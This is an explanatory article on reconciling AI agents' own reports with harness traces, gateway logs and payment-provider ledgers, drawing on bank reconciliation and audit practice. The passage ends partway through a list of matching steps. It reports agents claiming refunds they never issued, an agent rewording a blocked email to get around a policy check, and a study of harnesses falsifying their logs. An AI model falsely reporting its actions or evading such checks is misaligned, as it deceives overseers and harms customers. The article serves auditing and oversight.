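# Reconciling AI agents' self-reported actions with outside records

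## The agent's report, its software's trace, and the records others keep

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts on outside systems over many steps. It can send an email, issue a refund or change a file, then read the result and choose its next step. The agent, the software that runs it and the outside services it deals with each produce a record of what happened, and these records do not always agree. Reconciling them means comparing two records entry by entry, as a bookkeeper checks a firm's books against its bank statement, until every entry is either matched or identified as unmatched.

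The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its developer documentation for Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model decides when to request one. It writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and code run by the developer or Anthropic performs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The harness is the software that runs this loop, calling the model, executing its tool calls and recording what happened. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The model and harness leave separate accounts of the same run.

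### One refund, from the model to the bank

Suppose a firm's support agent handles refunds. A customer asks for $25 back, and after reading the firm's policy, the model decides to pay. It writes a tool call with the name of the refund tool, the payment to reverse and the amount, but no money has moved yet.

After that, the model learns about the refund only through text that the harness returns, even if it makes another call to look the refund up. At the end of the job, the model writes a final report telling the user what it did. This is the account most people read, but the model can write "I have refunded you" whether or not it made a tool call first. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes an earlier trial in which the model promised customers refunds that it never processed. Anthropic similarly distinguishes a flight-booking agent's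 closing message, "Your flight has been booked", from a reservation in the airline's database. Its sample test for a refund task checks which tools the agent called and, separately, the status of the refund afterwards.

The harness turns the model's request into a message to the payment provider, waits for the reply, and records both in the trace, the step-by-step record of the run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers capture inputs, tool invocations, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. Many traces contain less. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can tell that the agent did something but not what it did. Traces also seldom identify retries and approvals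 as such. In another example from the paper, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the trace records only the last step, nobody can tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the policy.

Even a perfect trace covers only the harness's side of the network connection. If the provider's reply is lost, the trace contains a request with no answer, and the provider may or may not have issued the refund.

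Some firms route an agent's calls through a gateway, a component between the agent and the services it uses, which keeps its own log. For the refund, that log might show the time, the account that made the call, the destination, the response and, if the gateway can read the message, the amount. A network proxy that only passes on encrypted traffic records little more than a connection and its size. For actions that never leave the machine, such as editing a file, the operating system's log serves the same purpose. These logs omit the agent's reasons and any call that took another route. They also identify the account used, which does not always identify the agent. In a constructed case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a mail gateway records four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, its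 log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

The payment provider is the counterparty, the outside party that receives the agent's action. Stripe, a large payment processor, documents the format of its refund entries in *The Refund object*. Each entry has an identifier, an amount in the smallest unit of the currency (2500 for $25), the payment it reverses, the time of its creation to the second, and a status such as pending, succeeded or failed. The sender can attach notes and pick one of three reasons: duplicate, fraudulent, or requested by the customer. The entry does not include the conversation with the customer, and it identifies the support case only if the firm's software put a case number in the notes. The ledger can also include refunds that staff issued by hand from a web dashboard, singly or in bulk, as Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains.

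One refund can also leave different numbers of entries in different records without anyone making a mistake. Stripe lets agents reach its systems through a server built on a common standard for connecting models to tools, and Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists refunds as an action for which the company can require a person's approval. The agent makes the call, a person approves the request on Stripe's site, and the agent repeats the call when the user tells it to. The trace then has two tool calls for the one refund in the ledger. If nobody approves the request within 24 hours, it expires, leaving a call in the trace and no refund. Stripe also logs the tool calls, so the counterparty alone holds two records, the log and the ledger.

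Stripe's records are limited too, because a ledger entry from the day of the refund doesn't prove that the customer has the money. Stripe passes the refund to the customer's bank, and the customer sees the credit roughly 5 to 10 business days later. If the customer has closed the account or there is a problem with the card, the bank returns the money, which can take up to 30 days, and Stripe changes the refund's status to failed.

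One refund can therefore have four accounts: the agent's final report, the harness's trace, the log of the gateway or operating system, and the counterparty's record. Different people set these up, often years apart, and there may be no shared reference to link them. tianpan.co's *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a practitioner's blog post, traces one emailed report through a chat log, an agent log, a tool log and a mail provider's log, and finds four kinds of identifier with no overlap. Anyone joining those logs has to match them by user name and approximate time. Where several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent.

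The accounts also differ in how independent their writers are of the events they record. The harness that executes the tool calls also writes the trace. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models read the source code for that audit, but two from different vendors both found no such record. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that when a bug or an attacker has corrupted an agent, the corrupted code also writes the log. Financial auditors reason similarly. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than the company's own. It does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient by themselves, and an agent's final report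 is about as reliable as those answers.

An independent record is one that neither the agent nor its harness can alter, because another party or process writes it. The provider's ledger qualifies, but whether a gateway's log does depends on who is checking the agent. Zhao counts a mail gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it, which is reasonable when the firm is checking its own agent. Figuera trusts nothing that the agent's operator controls, including gateways, and a customer in dispute with the firm would have reason to agree.

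### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

Two standard tests for a log, occurrence and completeness, come from financial auditing. Occurrence means that every action the log records happened, and completeness means that the log records every action that happened. ACCA's *The audit of assertions*, a guide for accountancy students, takes both from the international auditing standard ISA 315, and Zhao applies them to agents' logs. A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written, whether or not its contents are true. Engineers protect integrity with digital signatures or with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain.

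A log can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the agent refunded orders 1, 2 and 3 and nothing else.

| The log lists | How it came about | Occurrence | Completeness | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 1, 2 | The harness recorded all three; someone later deleted order 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Orders 1, 2, 3, 4 | The harness recorded all three; someone later added order 4 | No | Yes | No |
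| Orders 1, 2, 4 | The harness left out order 3 and invented order 4; nobody has touched the log since | No | No | Yes |

The log that lists orders 1, 2 and 4 is the most likely to mislead, because its signature or hash chain will still verify. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify that record in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in the other 14. The chain verified in all 28. The agent's log in Zhao's email case also has a valid signature, though it lists one fewer email than the gateway's log.

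Occurrence and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. In ACCA's example of a sales ledger, the auditor tests occurrence by picking ledger entries and looking for the customer order, dispatch note and invoice behind each. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the customer orders and looks for each one in the ledger. A check that starts from the ledger can't find a missing sale, because that sale has no ledger entry. Auditors get this wrong often enough that ACCA raised it in a December 2023 summary of its reviews of their files. Some had drawn their sales samples from ledger reports. Others had only checked that invoice numbers ran in sequence, which confirms only that the accounting system can number invoices in order. Unbroken step numbers in an agent's trace are equally weak evidence of completeness, because a harness can omit a step from the trace without skipping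 a number.

For the refunds, one check searches the provider's ledger for each refund listed in the trace. An invented refund won't appear there. But if the trace lists orders 1 and 2 and the ledger lists 1, 2 and 3, this check passes. Only checking each ledger entry against the trace reveals order 3.

An unmatched entry, one with no counterpart in the other record, shows that the two records disagree but not why. A refund that appears in the trace but not in the ledger may never have happened. It may also have happened but be missing from the ledger extract the firm downloaded, or the provider may have dated it to the following day. The comparison tests both whether the events in one record occurred and whether the other record is complete, so it cannot by itself show which record is wrong.

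### Two hundred refunds

Suppose the firm's agent handles 200 cases in a day, each for a refund of $25, and its final report reads "200 refunds issued". The payment provider's ledger for that day also shows 200 refunds, totaling $5,000. These matching totals don't show that every case received its refund, because nobody has yet paired the refunds in the ledger with the cases.

Working out why the records differ takes some knowledge of how harnesses, networks and payment systems behave when things go wrong. Deciding which record to believe depends on who wrote each one and who could have changed it. In audits of company accounts, the PCAOB requires an auditor who finds two sources inconsistent to do the work needed to resolve the conflict, and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit.

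## How banks and payment firms reconcile, and what carries over to agents

A firm keeps its own record, which accountants call the books, of the money in its bank account. The bank keeps another and sends the firm a statement. SPSCC's textbook chapter *LO 8.6 Define the Purpose of a Bank Reconciliation* explains that the two balances rarely agree on any given day, mostly because one side learns of a payment before the other does. A bank reconciliation is a document that lists the differences between the two balances and the cause of each.

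### A month-end bank reconciliation

Suppose the bank statement shows $12,400 at the end of the month and the books show $12,090. The bookkeeper ticks off every entry that appears in both records for the same amount. Four items are left over. The firm has sent out cheques totaling $900 that nobody has cashed yet. It paid in $500 on the last evening of the month, too late for the bank to record it. The bank charged a $30 fee that the firm hadn't entered, and a clerk entered a $380 cheque in the books as $320.

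The bookkeeper adjusts one of the two balances for each item. AccountingCoach, a teaching website, gives the rule as "Put it where it isn't." The uncashed cheques and the late deposit are missing from the bank's record, so the bookkeeper adjusts the bank's balance. The fee and the other $60 of the cheque are missing from the books, so the bookkeeper adjusts the books.

| | Bank statement | Books |
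|---|---|---|
| Balance shown | $12,400 | $12,090 |
| Cheques nobody has cashed | −$900 | |
| Deposit in transit | +$500 | |
| Bank fee | | −$30 |
| $380 cheque entered as $320 | | −$60 |
| Adjusted balance | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The records started $310 apart, but no single entry is worth $310, so searching for one missing payment of that amount would have failed. Their agreement at $12,000 doesn't fully prove that they are correct, because two equal and opposite mistakes would cancel out.

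The uncashed cheques and the deposit are timing differences. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online course texts, explains that the firm makes no entry for them because they clear once the recipients cash the cheques and the bank records the deposit. The fee and the misrecorded cheque do need entries, and the books will stay $90 too high until the bookkeeper makes both. If the bank had made a mistake, the firm would ask the bank to fix it and leave its own books unchanged.

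To correct the record of the cheque, the bookkeeper adds a new entry for $60 and leaves the $320 entry unchanged, so anyone who reads the books later can see both the mistake and its correction. Payment companies build the same rule into their software. Square's *Books, an immutable double-entry accounting database service* (2019) describes a database with no command for changing a past entry, so an engineer who records a payment wrongly has to write a second entry that corrects the first.

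Swiss banks follow the rule too. SIX's *Business Rules for Payments and Cash Management* (2026) sets out how they use ISO 20022, the international standard for payment messages. A bank can correct a booking only through a reversal that the customer can see. During the day, though, the bank may report reservations, which are provisional entries it can still change or delete. These appear in the intraday report but not in the end-of-day statement, so a customer who reconciles at noon could match an entry that is gone by evening.

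### Three records of a card payment

When a shop takes card payments, a payment processor handles the money before the bank does. The processor's settlement report gives the shop a third record, alongside its own orders and its bank account. Glenbrook's *Merchant Payments Operations* defines three-way reconciliation as comparing the orders with the report, and the report with the bank account. If a shop compares only the orders and the report, they can match even when the money never reached its bank.

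PayPal's *Reconciliation Walkthrough* gives an example that starts with a bank statement showing a deposit of $890.49 and a transfer reference. The shop looks up that reference in the processor's report and finds a summary line showing $1,015.49 in sales less $125.00 in refunds. It then lists every transaction with the same reference, four sales and two refunds, and checks that they add up to the deposit. Last, it matches each transaction to an order in its own system by order number, which works only if the shop sent the order number with the payment.

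Hyperswitch's *Reconciliation Architecture for US Merchants* (2026), a software vendor's description of its own product, divides reconciliation into two matching problems. Each order is matched to one processor entry by transaction reference, while many processor entries are matched to one bank deposit by batch reference, because a deposit covers a whole batch. Applying a one-to-one rule to bank deposits would produce a false mismatch for every payment in a batch. Each rule checks one reference first, uses others if that one is absent, and then compares details such as amount, currency and status. People deal with whatever the rules can't match.

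Some differences are too small or ordinary to be worth investigating, so firms set tolerances. Hyperswitch allows a range of dates when it matches bank deposits, since US bank transfers usually take a day or two to settle. Staff can also accept a one-cent rounding difference, and the software records who approved it and why.

The software also records what it expects to see next. An order creates an expected entry for the settlement. The processor's file confirms that entry and creates another for the bank deposit. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the software flags the entry as missing. Somebody has to set that time for each rule, because otherwise the software never flags the entry.

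Accountants sort unmatched entries by how long they have been open, a practice they call ageing. A difference that is one day old is probably due to timing, but one that is still open after two months probably has another cause.

Much of the work comes from late or messy files. Uber's *Streamlining Financial Precision* (2024) describes reconciling about 1.2 billion settlements a month from more than 50 processors. Uber matches them on a reference that it and the processor both stored at the time of payment. The processor's data can arrive a week after the trip, and unmatched entries go into a queue for another attempt. The files contain duplicates, wrong or missing references, and dates in unexpected formats. In an example from Hyperswitch, software that can't read the dates in some rows drops those rows, so the payments look missing although the processor reported them. A script that skips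 unreadable lines in an agent's log would make reported actions look missing in the same way.

When money arrives and nobody can tell whose it is, bookkeepers put it in a suspense account, a temporary account for entries they can't yet place, so that the overall total stays right while they look for the owner. The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires something similar of payment firms that hold customers' money. They must record such money as "unallocated relevant funds" and assign it to a customer by the end of the next business day.

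Payment companies catch many errors with double entry, which records every movement of money twice, out of one account and into another, so that the two entries sum to zero. Stripe's *Ledger* describes how the company applies this inside its own systems. A new charge puts a balance into a temporary clearing account, and a later event moves it out to the business that earned it. If all goes well, the clearing account then holds zero. In one of Stripe's examples, the second event names business B when it should name business A, which leaves balances in two clearing accounts. A search for clearing accounts with nonzero balances finds the fault among billions of events.

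That search misses cases where neither event reached the ledger, because the clearing account is then at zero and looks correct. Stripe therefore also checks that every identifier in the source database has an event in the ledger, and it estimates from past patterns when data should have arrived.

Stripe is also the only one of these companies to give a success rate. Its ledger takes in five billion events a day, and Stripe verifies 99.99% of the dollar volume within four days. At that rate, about $1.86 million of the $18.6 billion it processed over one Black Friday weekend would still be unverified after four days. Because the rate measures dollars rather than payments, the unverified amount could include thousands of small failures.

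None of this helps much if one person controls both the payments and the check on them, because that person could pay themselves and write the payment off as a known difference. Lumen Learning advises that the person who reconciles the account should have no part in paying money out, and that the bank should send the statement directly to that person so fewer people can alter it.

### What carries over to agents

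Reconciliation needs two records kept by different parties. For the refund agent, these are the harness's trace and the provider's ledger, and they have to stay separate. The FCA (2025) requires payment firms to keep their own records apart from those they get from banks, and lets them build their records from outside data only where no other method is reasonable. A harness that fills in a refund's amount from the provider's reply is building its record from outside data, which the rule restricts. Matching that amount against the provider's ledger only compares the provider's data with itself. The firm's own record is the request, which the harness logged before the provider replied.

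A record called a ledger may still come from a single source. In *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a language model reads the full trace of an agent's run and writes what the paper calls a ledger of the agent's actions for a monitor to read later. The model is instructed to keep exact identifiers and amounts and to separate established facts from uncertain ones. This may make the run easier to review, but the ledger is based only on the trace. Comparing the two would test the summary's accuracy but wouldn't reveal anything the agent did outside the trace.

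Regular cut-offs, the moments that decide which period an action counts in, carry over easily to agents. The FCA makes firms choose a fixed time, reconcile as of that time at least once each reconciliation day, and record when they did it, what they did and what they found. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, describes two kinds of daily check under these rules, one within the firm's own records and another between those records and the banks' records. A firm with a refund agent could do both by comparing the agent's trace with its own case files, then with the provider's ledger.

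The kinds of difference carry over as well, along with the response to each.

| In a bank reconciliation | With a refund agent | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient hasn't cashed a cheque | The trace has a refund at 23:59 that the provider dated the next day | Waits, then checks the next day's ledger |
| The bank charged a fee that isn't in the books | A member of staff issued a refund by hand, so the trace lacks it | Adds an entry to its own record |
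| A clerk entered a $380 cheque as $320 | The harness logged a refund of 2,500 cents as $2,500 | Adds a correcting entry and keeps the original |
| The bank took a cheque from the wrong customer's account | The provider reversed the wrong payment | Asks the provider to correct it |

A correcting entry does less for an agent than for a bank. When a bank reverses a booking, the customer's balance changes, but correcting an agent's trace changes only the trace. If the agent refunded the wrong customer and both the trace and the outside record show this accurately, neither record needs correcting, and the firm has to take some new action to get the money back. It may have no way to take back an email sent to the wrong person.

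Separation of duties also applies to agents. The agent that issues refunds shouldn't reconcile them, and whoever reconciles them should get the provider's ledger directly, through an account the agent can't use.

### What doesn't carry over, and what can replace it

An agent's trace records each step only once, so unlike in double-entry bookkeeping, a missing line doesn't make the totals disagree. The closest replacement is the expected entry. Before a call goes out, the harness or gateway opens an item with its own reference, and only a record from the counterparty can close it. Anything still open after a set time needs investigating. The method also works for actions that don't involve money, and Stripe applies the same bookkeeping to internal work such as parsing reports and analysing bills. It can't catch an action for which nobody opened an item, so the firm also has to check the counterparty's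 entries against its own.

When agents from several firms deal with each other, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each firm sign the record of its own agents' actions within its systems. The signature commits the firm to one version of events, whether or not that version is true. If both sides of a transaction sign, their records can work somewhat like the matching debit and credit in double-entry bookkeeping.

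Many of an agent's actions also have no amount. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) counts any tool call, approval decision, delegation request, file write or database change as an action. Bookkeepers use amounts to confirm that two entries belong together, to total a column, and to judge which differences matter. An agent's reconciler can confirm a pair by comparing the recipient, the file name or a fingerprint of the content. But one extra space changes a fingerprint completely, so fingerprints can't allow for small differences the way a one-cent tolerance does. Counts of each kind of action can replace totals, though they won't reveal an email that went out with the wrong text.

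Judging the importance of an unmatched action is harder, because a match rate counts a deleted database and a routine file write as one action each. A firm that matched 9,999 of its agent's 10,000 actions could report a rate as good as Stripe's even if the unmatched action was the deletion of a database. The firm needs to decide beforehand which kinds of action are serious and report those separately.

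Unlike banks, most services an agent uses don't send statements. Mambu's *camt.053.001.08 XSD schema and business logic* describes the standard end-of-day statement, which contains opening and closing balances and the entries booked in the period. The opening balance plus the entries should equal the closing balance, so a customer can tell if an entry is missing. A list of refunds or sent emails downloaded from a service has no such check, so a partial download can look the same as a full one.

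For files and databases, a firm can make its own equivalent of a bank statement by taking a snapshot before the agent starts and another when it finishes. The first snapshot plus the recorded changes should give the second. The snapshots will miss any file the agent created and then deleted, and they will include changes made by other people, which someone has to explain. For email, the firm can ask the mail server's operator for a regular export that includes the operator's own message count.

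Payment rules warn against using a service's immediate reply in place of a statement. When a customer sends a Swiss bank a payment order, the bank answers at once with a status message. SIX tells customers not to reconcile against that message, because it doesn't confirm that the bank carried out the payment. For instant payments, banks can now send a status for each transaction that does confirm the payment was carried out. Anyone who reads replies in an agent's trace needs to know which kind the service sends.

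One instruction can also have many effects. Banks see a milder form of this. In an example from Lumen Learning, a bank recovers a $3,500 debt for a firm, keeps $500 as its fee and deposits $3,000, so the firm makes three entries for one deposit. With batches, the bank supplies a breakdown. An agent's tool call might run a script that changes hundreds of files without supplying one. The developer can supply part of the breakdown by listing the effects that a successful call to each tool should have. A correlation identifier, a reference that travels with the call so that every system can log the same value, then links the effects.

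SIX distinguishes payment references that change at each step of the chain from those that pass unchanged from payer to payee. One of the unchanged references is unique worldwide and helps firms track a payment across several parties, but it contains no information about the underlying business, which limits its use for reconciliation. Similarly, an identifier can link five effects to one tool call, but it can't be used to tell whether there should have been five.

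The largest gap is in detecting reads. An agent that reads 200 customer files changes no balance or snapshot, so the arithmetic above can't detect it. The only evidence is a log made at the time, either the service's own access log or the log of a gateway that handled the request. Without one of these, the firm can't reconstruct the reads afterwards, so it has to turn on the access log or send the agent's requests through a logging gateway before the agent starts work.

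## Fixing the claim and collecting the records

Reconciliation starts with writing down exactly what the agent's claim means and what period it covers, before anyone reads a log. A final report of "200 refunds issued" can mean that all 200 cases got their refund, or that the agent issued no refund without a matching case. Either can be true while the other is false. Someone who settles the meaning after seeing the records can choose the one that fits, or move the cut-off to exclude an entry that contradicts the claim.

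Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Someone must also be able to obtain those records. The definition adapts a test from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that requires practitioners to check for suitable criteria and obtainable evidence before they accept a job. "Our agent is safe" doesn't meet the definition. Neither does "a person approves every external email", the claim in Zhao's constructed case, because it specifies no policy version, period, record or writer.

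Zhao's rewritten email claim appears below, next to a similar one for the refund agent.

| | External emails | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends the email, a signed-in person approves its recipient and attachment | Refund policy, version 4: each refund reverses the payment in one case file, once, for no more than the customer paid |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Refunds issued through the agent's own account on 6 March 2026, by the provider's clock |
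| Records and writers | Agent's log (the agent); permissions log (the authorization server, which issues permissions); delivery log (the mail gateway) | Trace (the harness); case files (the support system); refund ledger (the payment provider) |
| Rule | One email without a permission contradicts the claim; support requires a permission for every delivery | One refund without a case contradicts the claim; support requires a case for every ledger entry |

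Both claims are narrower than the sentences they replace. The email claim leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents sent to one recipient. The refund claim doesn't cover customers who were owed a refund but didn't get one. Covering them would take a second claim and a check that starts from the case files.

Zhao's rule has three possible verdicts. The verdict is "contradicted" if the records establish that an action within the claim broke the policy. If the breach is a missing permission or other absence, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant time. The verdict is "supported" only if there is evidence that the records captured every action the claim covers and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

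### One month of emails

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do in March but not what it did, so the claim is undecidable.

With all three logs, the auditor can confirm that an individual email followed the policy. For one email, the agent's log includes a permission's reference number. The authorization server recorded a person approving that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway computes its own fingerprint of every attachment, and for this email it matches the one in the permission. This email followed the policy, but the claim requires the same result for every other delivery in March.

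Another email went to a press address after the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. The authorization server's log is complete for the period and contains no permission for this email, so the email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may well have meant to approve it, but P-7 requires a permission from the server, and the only evidence of approval is a confirmation logged by the agent's own interface.

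The agent's log records no permission or correlation identifier for a third email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A permission may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao treats this email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

The fourth email, the last case, appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. The auditor can't identify the sender from the account alone, but could if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email. Even without the press email, the March claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every delivery to a permission.

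### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Zhao proves that some sets of records can never support a claim, however carefully anyone reads them. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

1. Two different histories can leave exactly the same records. Since a rule sees only the records, it returns the same verdict for both.
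2. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, "supported" would be wrong for one and "contradicted" wrong for the other. A sound rule has to return "undecidable".
3. Suppose the agent's log lists emails A and B, both with permissions. In one history the agent sent only those two. In the other it also sent C, without permission, and left it out of the log.
4. The log is identical in both histories, so no sound rule that reads only this log can return "supported".

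Signatures and hash chains don't change the result, because the entries for A and B verify in both histories and nobody wrote one for C. Giving an outsider a copy of the log's fingerprint doesn't help either, because the fingerprint is the same in both histories. A gateway that records every outgoing email does change the result, because C then appears in only one history's records.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's side recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody approved it.

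An auditor with limited time can disprove a claim with one well-documented exception, but needs records of the whole period to support it. If an agent claims it had permission for every email it sent, an email that certainly went out and a complete permissions log with no entry for it are enough to disprove the claim, even if other records are missing.

A claim needs an outside record to support it, but that record may not be enough. If the agent can also send email through a web service that bypasses the gateway, the gateway's log can omit emails, just as the agent's own log can.

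### When the assumptions fail

The proofs use a simplified model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents one. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter those records. The model also assumes that an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

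Dropping any of these assumptions doesn't affect the impossibility result, because it only adds ways for a true history and a false one to produce the same records. But it does weaken the other two verdicts.

A log does not prove that an action took place if the audited party can invent its entries. Harness logs can contain invented entries, as some of the falsified aider logs did. In the case of the press email, the gateway shows a delivery from the agent's account, and the agent's own entry identifies the agent as the sender. If that entry could be false, establishing the contradiction requires another source for the sender's identity.

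If the gateway misses emails, matching every delivery it lists no longer supports the claim. If the authorization server loses entries and nobody notices, an approved email looks unapproved and the auditor wrongly contradicts the claim. If the agent's operators can edit the gateway's log, it counts as one of their own records, and the argument about emails A, B and C applies to it too. And if the agent can act through a person's signed-in session, a recorded permission doesn't show that the person approved anything.

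"Supported" is also a stricter verdict than a financial auditor's opinion. Zhao sets aside materiality, which lets auditors disregard errors too small to matter, and sampling, which lets them test only some entries. A firm with a good gateway and two unexplained emails out of ten thousand gets the same "undecidable" verdict as a firm with no gateway. The accompanying list of missing records distinguishes the two firms, so a report that gives only the verdict leaves out the more useful part. Nobody has tried the method on a real deployment yet. Zhao suggests testing it by planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of the records, and scoring the verdicts.

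### Coverage and fidelity

A log can list every action and still be useless for matching. Nian and colleagues measure the two qualities separately.

- Action Coverage Rate = actions with at least one field in the record ÷ all actions that matter to the policy
- Record Fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of needed fields present ÷ fields needed

The needed fields are the smallest set that would let someone reconstruct the action's outside effect. For a refund, suppose these are the operation, the payment it reversed, the amount and the outcome. The agent issued 200 refunds of $25, and four harnesses might have logged them like this.

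| Log | Refunds listed | Fields in each entry | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | Operation | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 200 | Operation, amount, outcome | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 200 | Operation, payment, amount | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 150 | All four | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Log A contains the line "refund" 200 times, and log B adds the amounts, so both agree with the provider's totals. Neither includes the payment reference, so nobody can tell whose refund an entry describes. Log C has the same fidelity score as log B, but a reconciler can check each of its entries against the ledger, which supplies the outcome missing from the log. Log D allows a full check of 150 refunds but leaves 50 ledger entries unmatched.

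Fidelity weighs all fields equally, so a firm should check which fields are missing before relying on the score. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds.

Coverage is harder to calculate than it looks because its denominator is the number of actions that actually happened, which can't be determined from the log being tested. For refunds, that number is the count in the provider's ledger, excluding refunds that staff issued by hand.

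A value missing from a log usually can't be recovered unless it left a trace in another entry, and signing an old log protects it only against changes made after the signing. Nian and colleagues built a checkpoint that logs each call's full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

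### The fields to record, and what the drafts leave out

Several proposals for a standard agent log are circulating as drafts at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents should prove their identity and get permission to act. An IETF working group has adopted this draft, which has continued since September as *AI Identity Management System*. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format. No working group had adopted it when it was revised in August. The table compares the fields a reconciler needs with the minimum in the July text of the identity draft (IETF, 2026) and with Sharif's format.

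| Field | Use in matching | IETF identity draft | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | Joins entries in different logs | Required | Not required; its identifiers link entries within one log |
| Time | Narrows the search and settles the cut-off | Required | Required, with the offset from universal time |
| Agent's identity | Separates its actions from those of staff | Required | Required |
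| Service or tool, and operation | Pairs like with like | Required | Required |
| Arguments that determine the effect | Shows who got what | Not required | As a hash only |
| Outcome | Separates attempts from completed actions | Only whether the agent had permission | Required |
| Counterparty's reference, such as a refund number | Finds the exact ledger entry | Not required | Not required |
| Writer of the entry | Shows whose word it is | Not required | Required if the writer isn't the agent |

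A reconciler also needs any idempotency key, a reference sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once. If two attempts have the same key, they were meant as one refund.

The most serious gap is that the identity draft's minimum doesn't include an action's arguments. An entry that meets it could read "refund, permitted, 10:02" without the payment or the amount, much like log A. Zhao found the same omission in the September version, and notes that OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does ask firms to log such arguments in its security guidance. The identity draft is stricter about approvals. A click in the agent's interface doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server has issued a permission for it. This distinction decided the case of the press email.

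Sharif's format replaces arguments with a hash to protect personal data. A hash works well when both sides compute it over the same file, as with the email attachments. For a refund, the reconciler would have to rebuild the whole request from the ledger entry, including any free-text note, and hash that. If the hashes differ, the reconciler can't tell from them which part of the request is different. Sharif's March draft lets firms keep the original data in a separate system, linked by the entry's identifier, and a reconciler should ask for access to that system at the start.

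In the March draft's worked example, a payment agent transfers £500, and the log contains six entries linked in a hash chain. None includes the recipient or the bank's reference for the payment. The amount appears only as a "cost estimate" attached to the agent's decision, and no entry records the payment service's reply. Anyone matching this log to a bank statement would have to rely on the time and the estimate.

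The August revision adds a field that shows whether the harness wrote an entry before or after the action. In an entry written before the action, the outcome "success" means only that the agent had permission to go ahead. A script that counts every "success" as a refund could count one refund twice, or count one that never went out.

Two other drafts address parts of the problem. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record, made before the call, with a hash of the exact request that the system permitted, and a second record with a hash of the request it sent. Matching hashes show that the request didn't change between those two points, but not that the counterparty acted on it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, would have the user's side, the agent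 and the service each write records that share a trace identifier. The service would record the request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. Their sample entry for a calendar booking, whose format is only illustrative, omits the event's date and title. They say the design can't handle a service that refuses to keep records, or operators who all collude.

Since no adopted standard guarantees the fields, whoever collects the records has to check each source before the period starts. They should note who exports the log, what period and time zone it covers, and whether any hours are missing, then look for the fields in the table in one sample entry. GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the documentation for a test feature of its software-development platform, shows the kinds of problems such a check can find. A gateway writes the entries, which helps, but the platform doesn't store them until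 an administrator turns storage on. Customers who run their own gateway also have to set it to forward the entries, or none reach the report. For some kinds of task, the entries include the names of the tools but not their inputs or outputs. By default, the author of each entry is a service account, and the person who started the session appears in a separate details field, so searching for that person in the author field finds nothing.

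## Matching entries between two logs

For the refund agent, the reconciler matches each entry in the harness's trace with the entry in the payment provider's ledger that describes the same action. It applies the most reliable test first and uses weaker tests only on entries that are still unmatched.

1. Copy both logs and convert the copies to the same fields and units. "$25.00" in the trace and 2500 in the ledger become the same number, all times go into universal time, and each row describes one action. Count the rows before and after to catch any that the script skipped. Mark entries that the other log could never contain, such as refunds that staff issued by hand.
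2. Pair entries that share a correlation identifier. Then compare the other fields of each pair, and report a different amount or recipient as an error to investigate.
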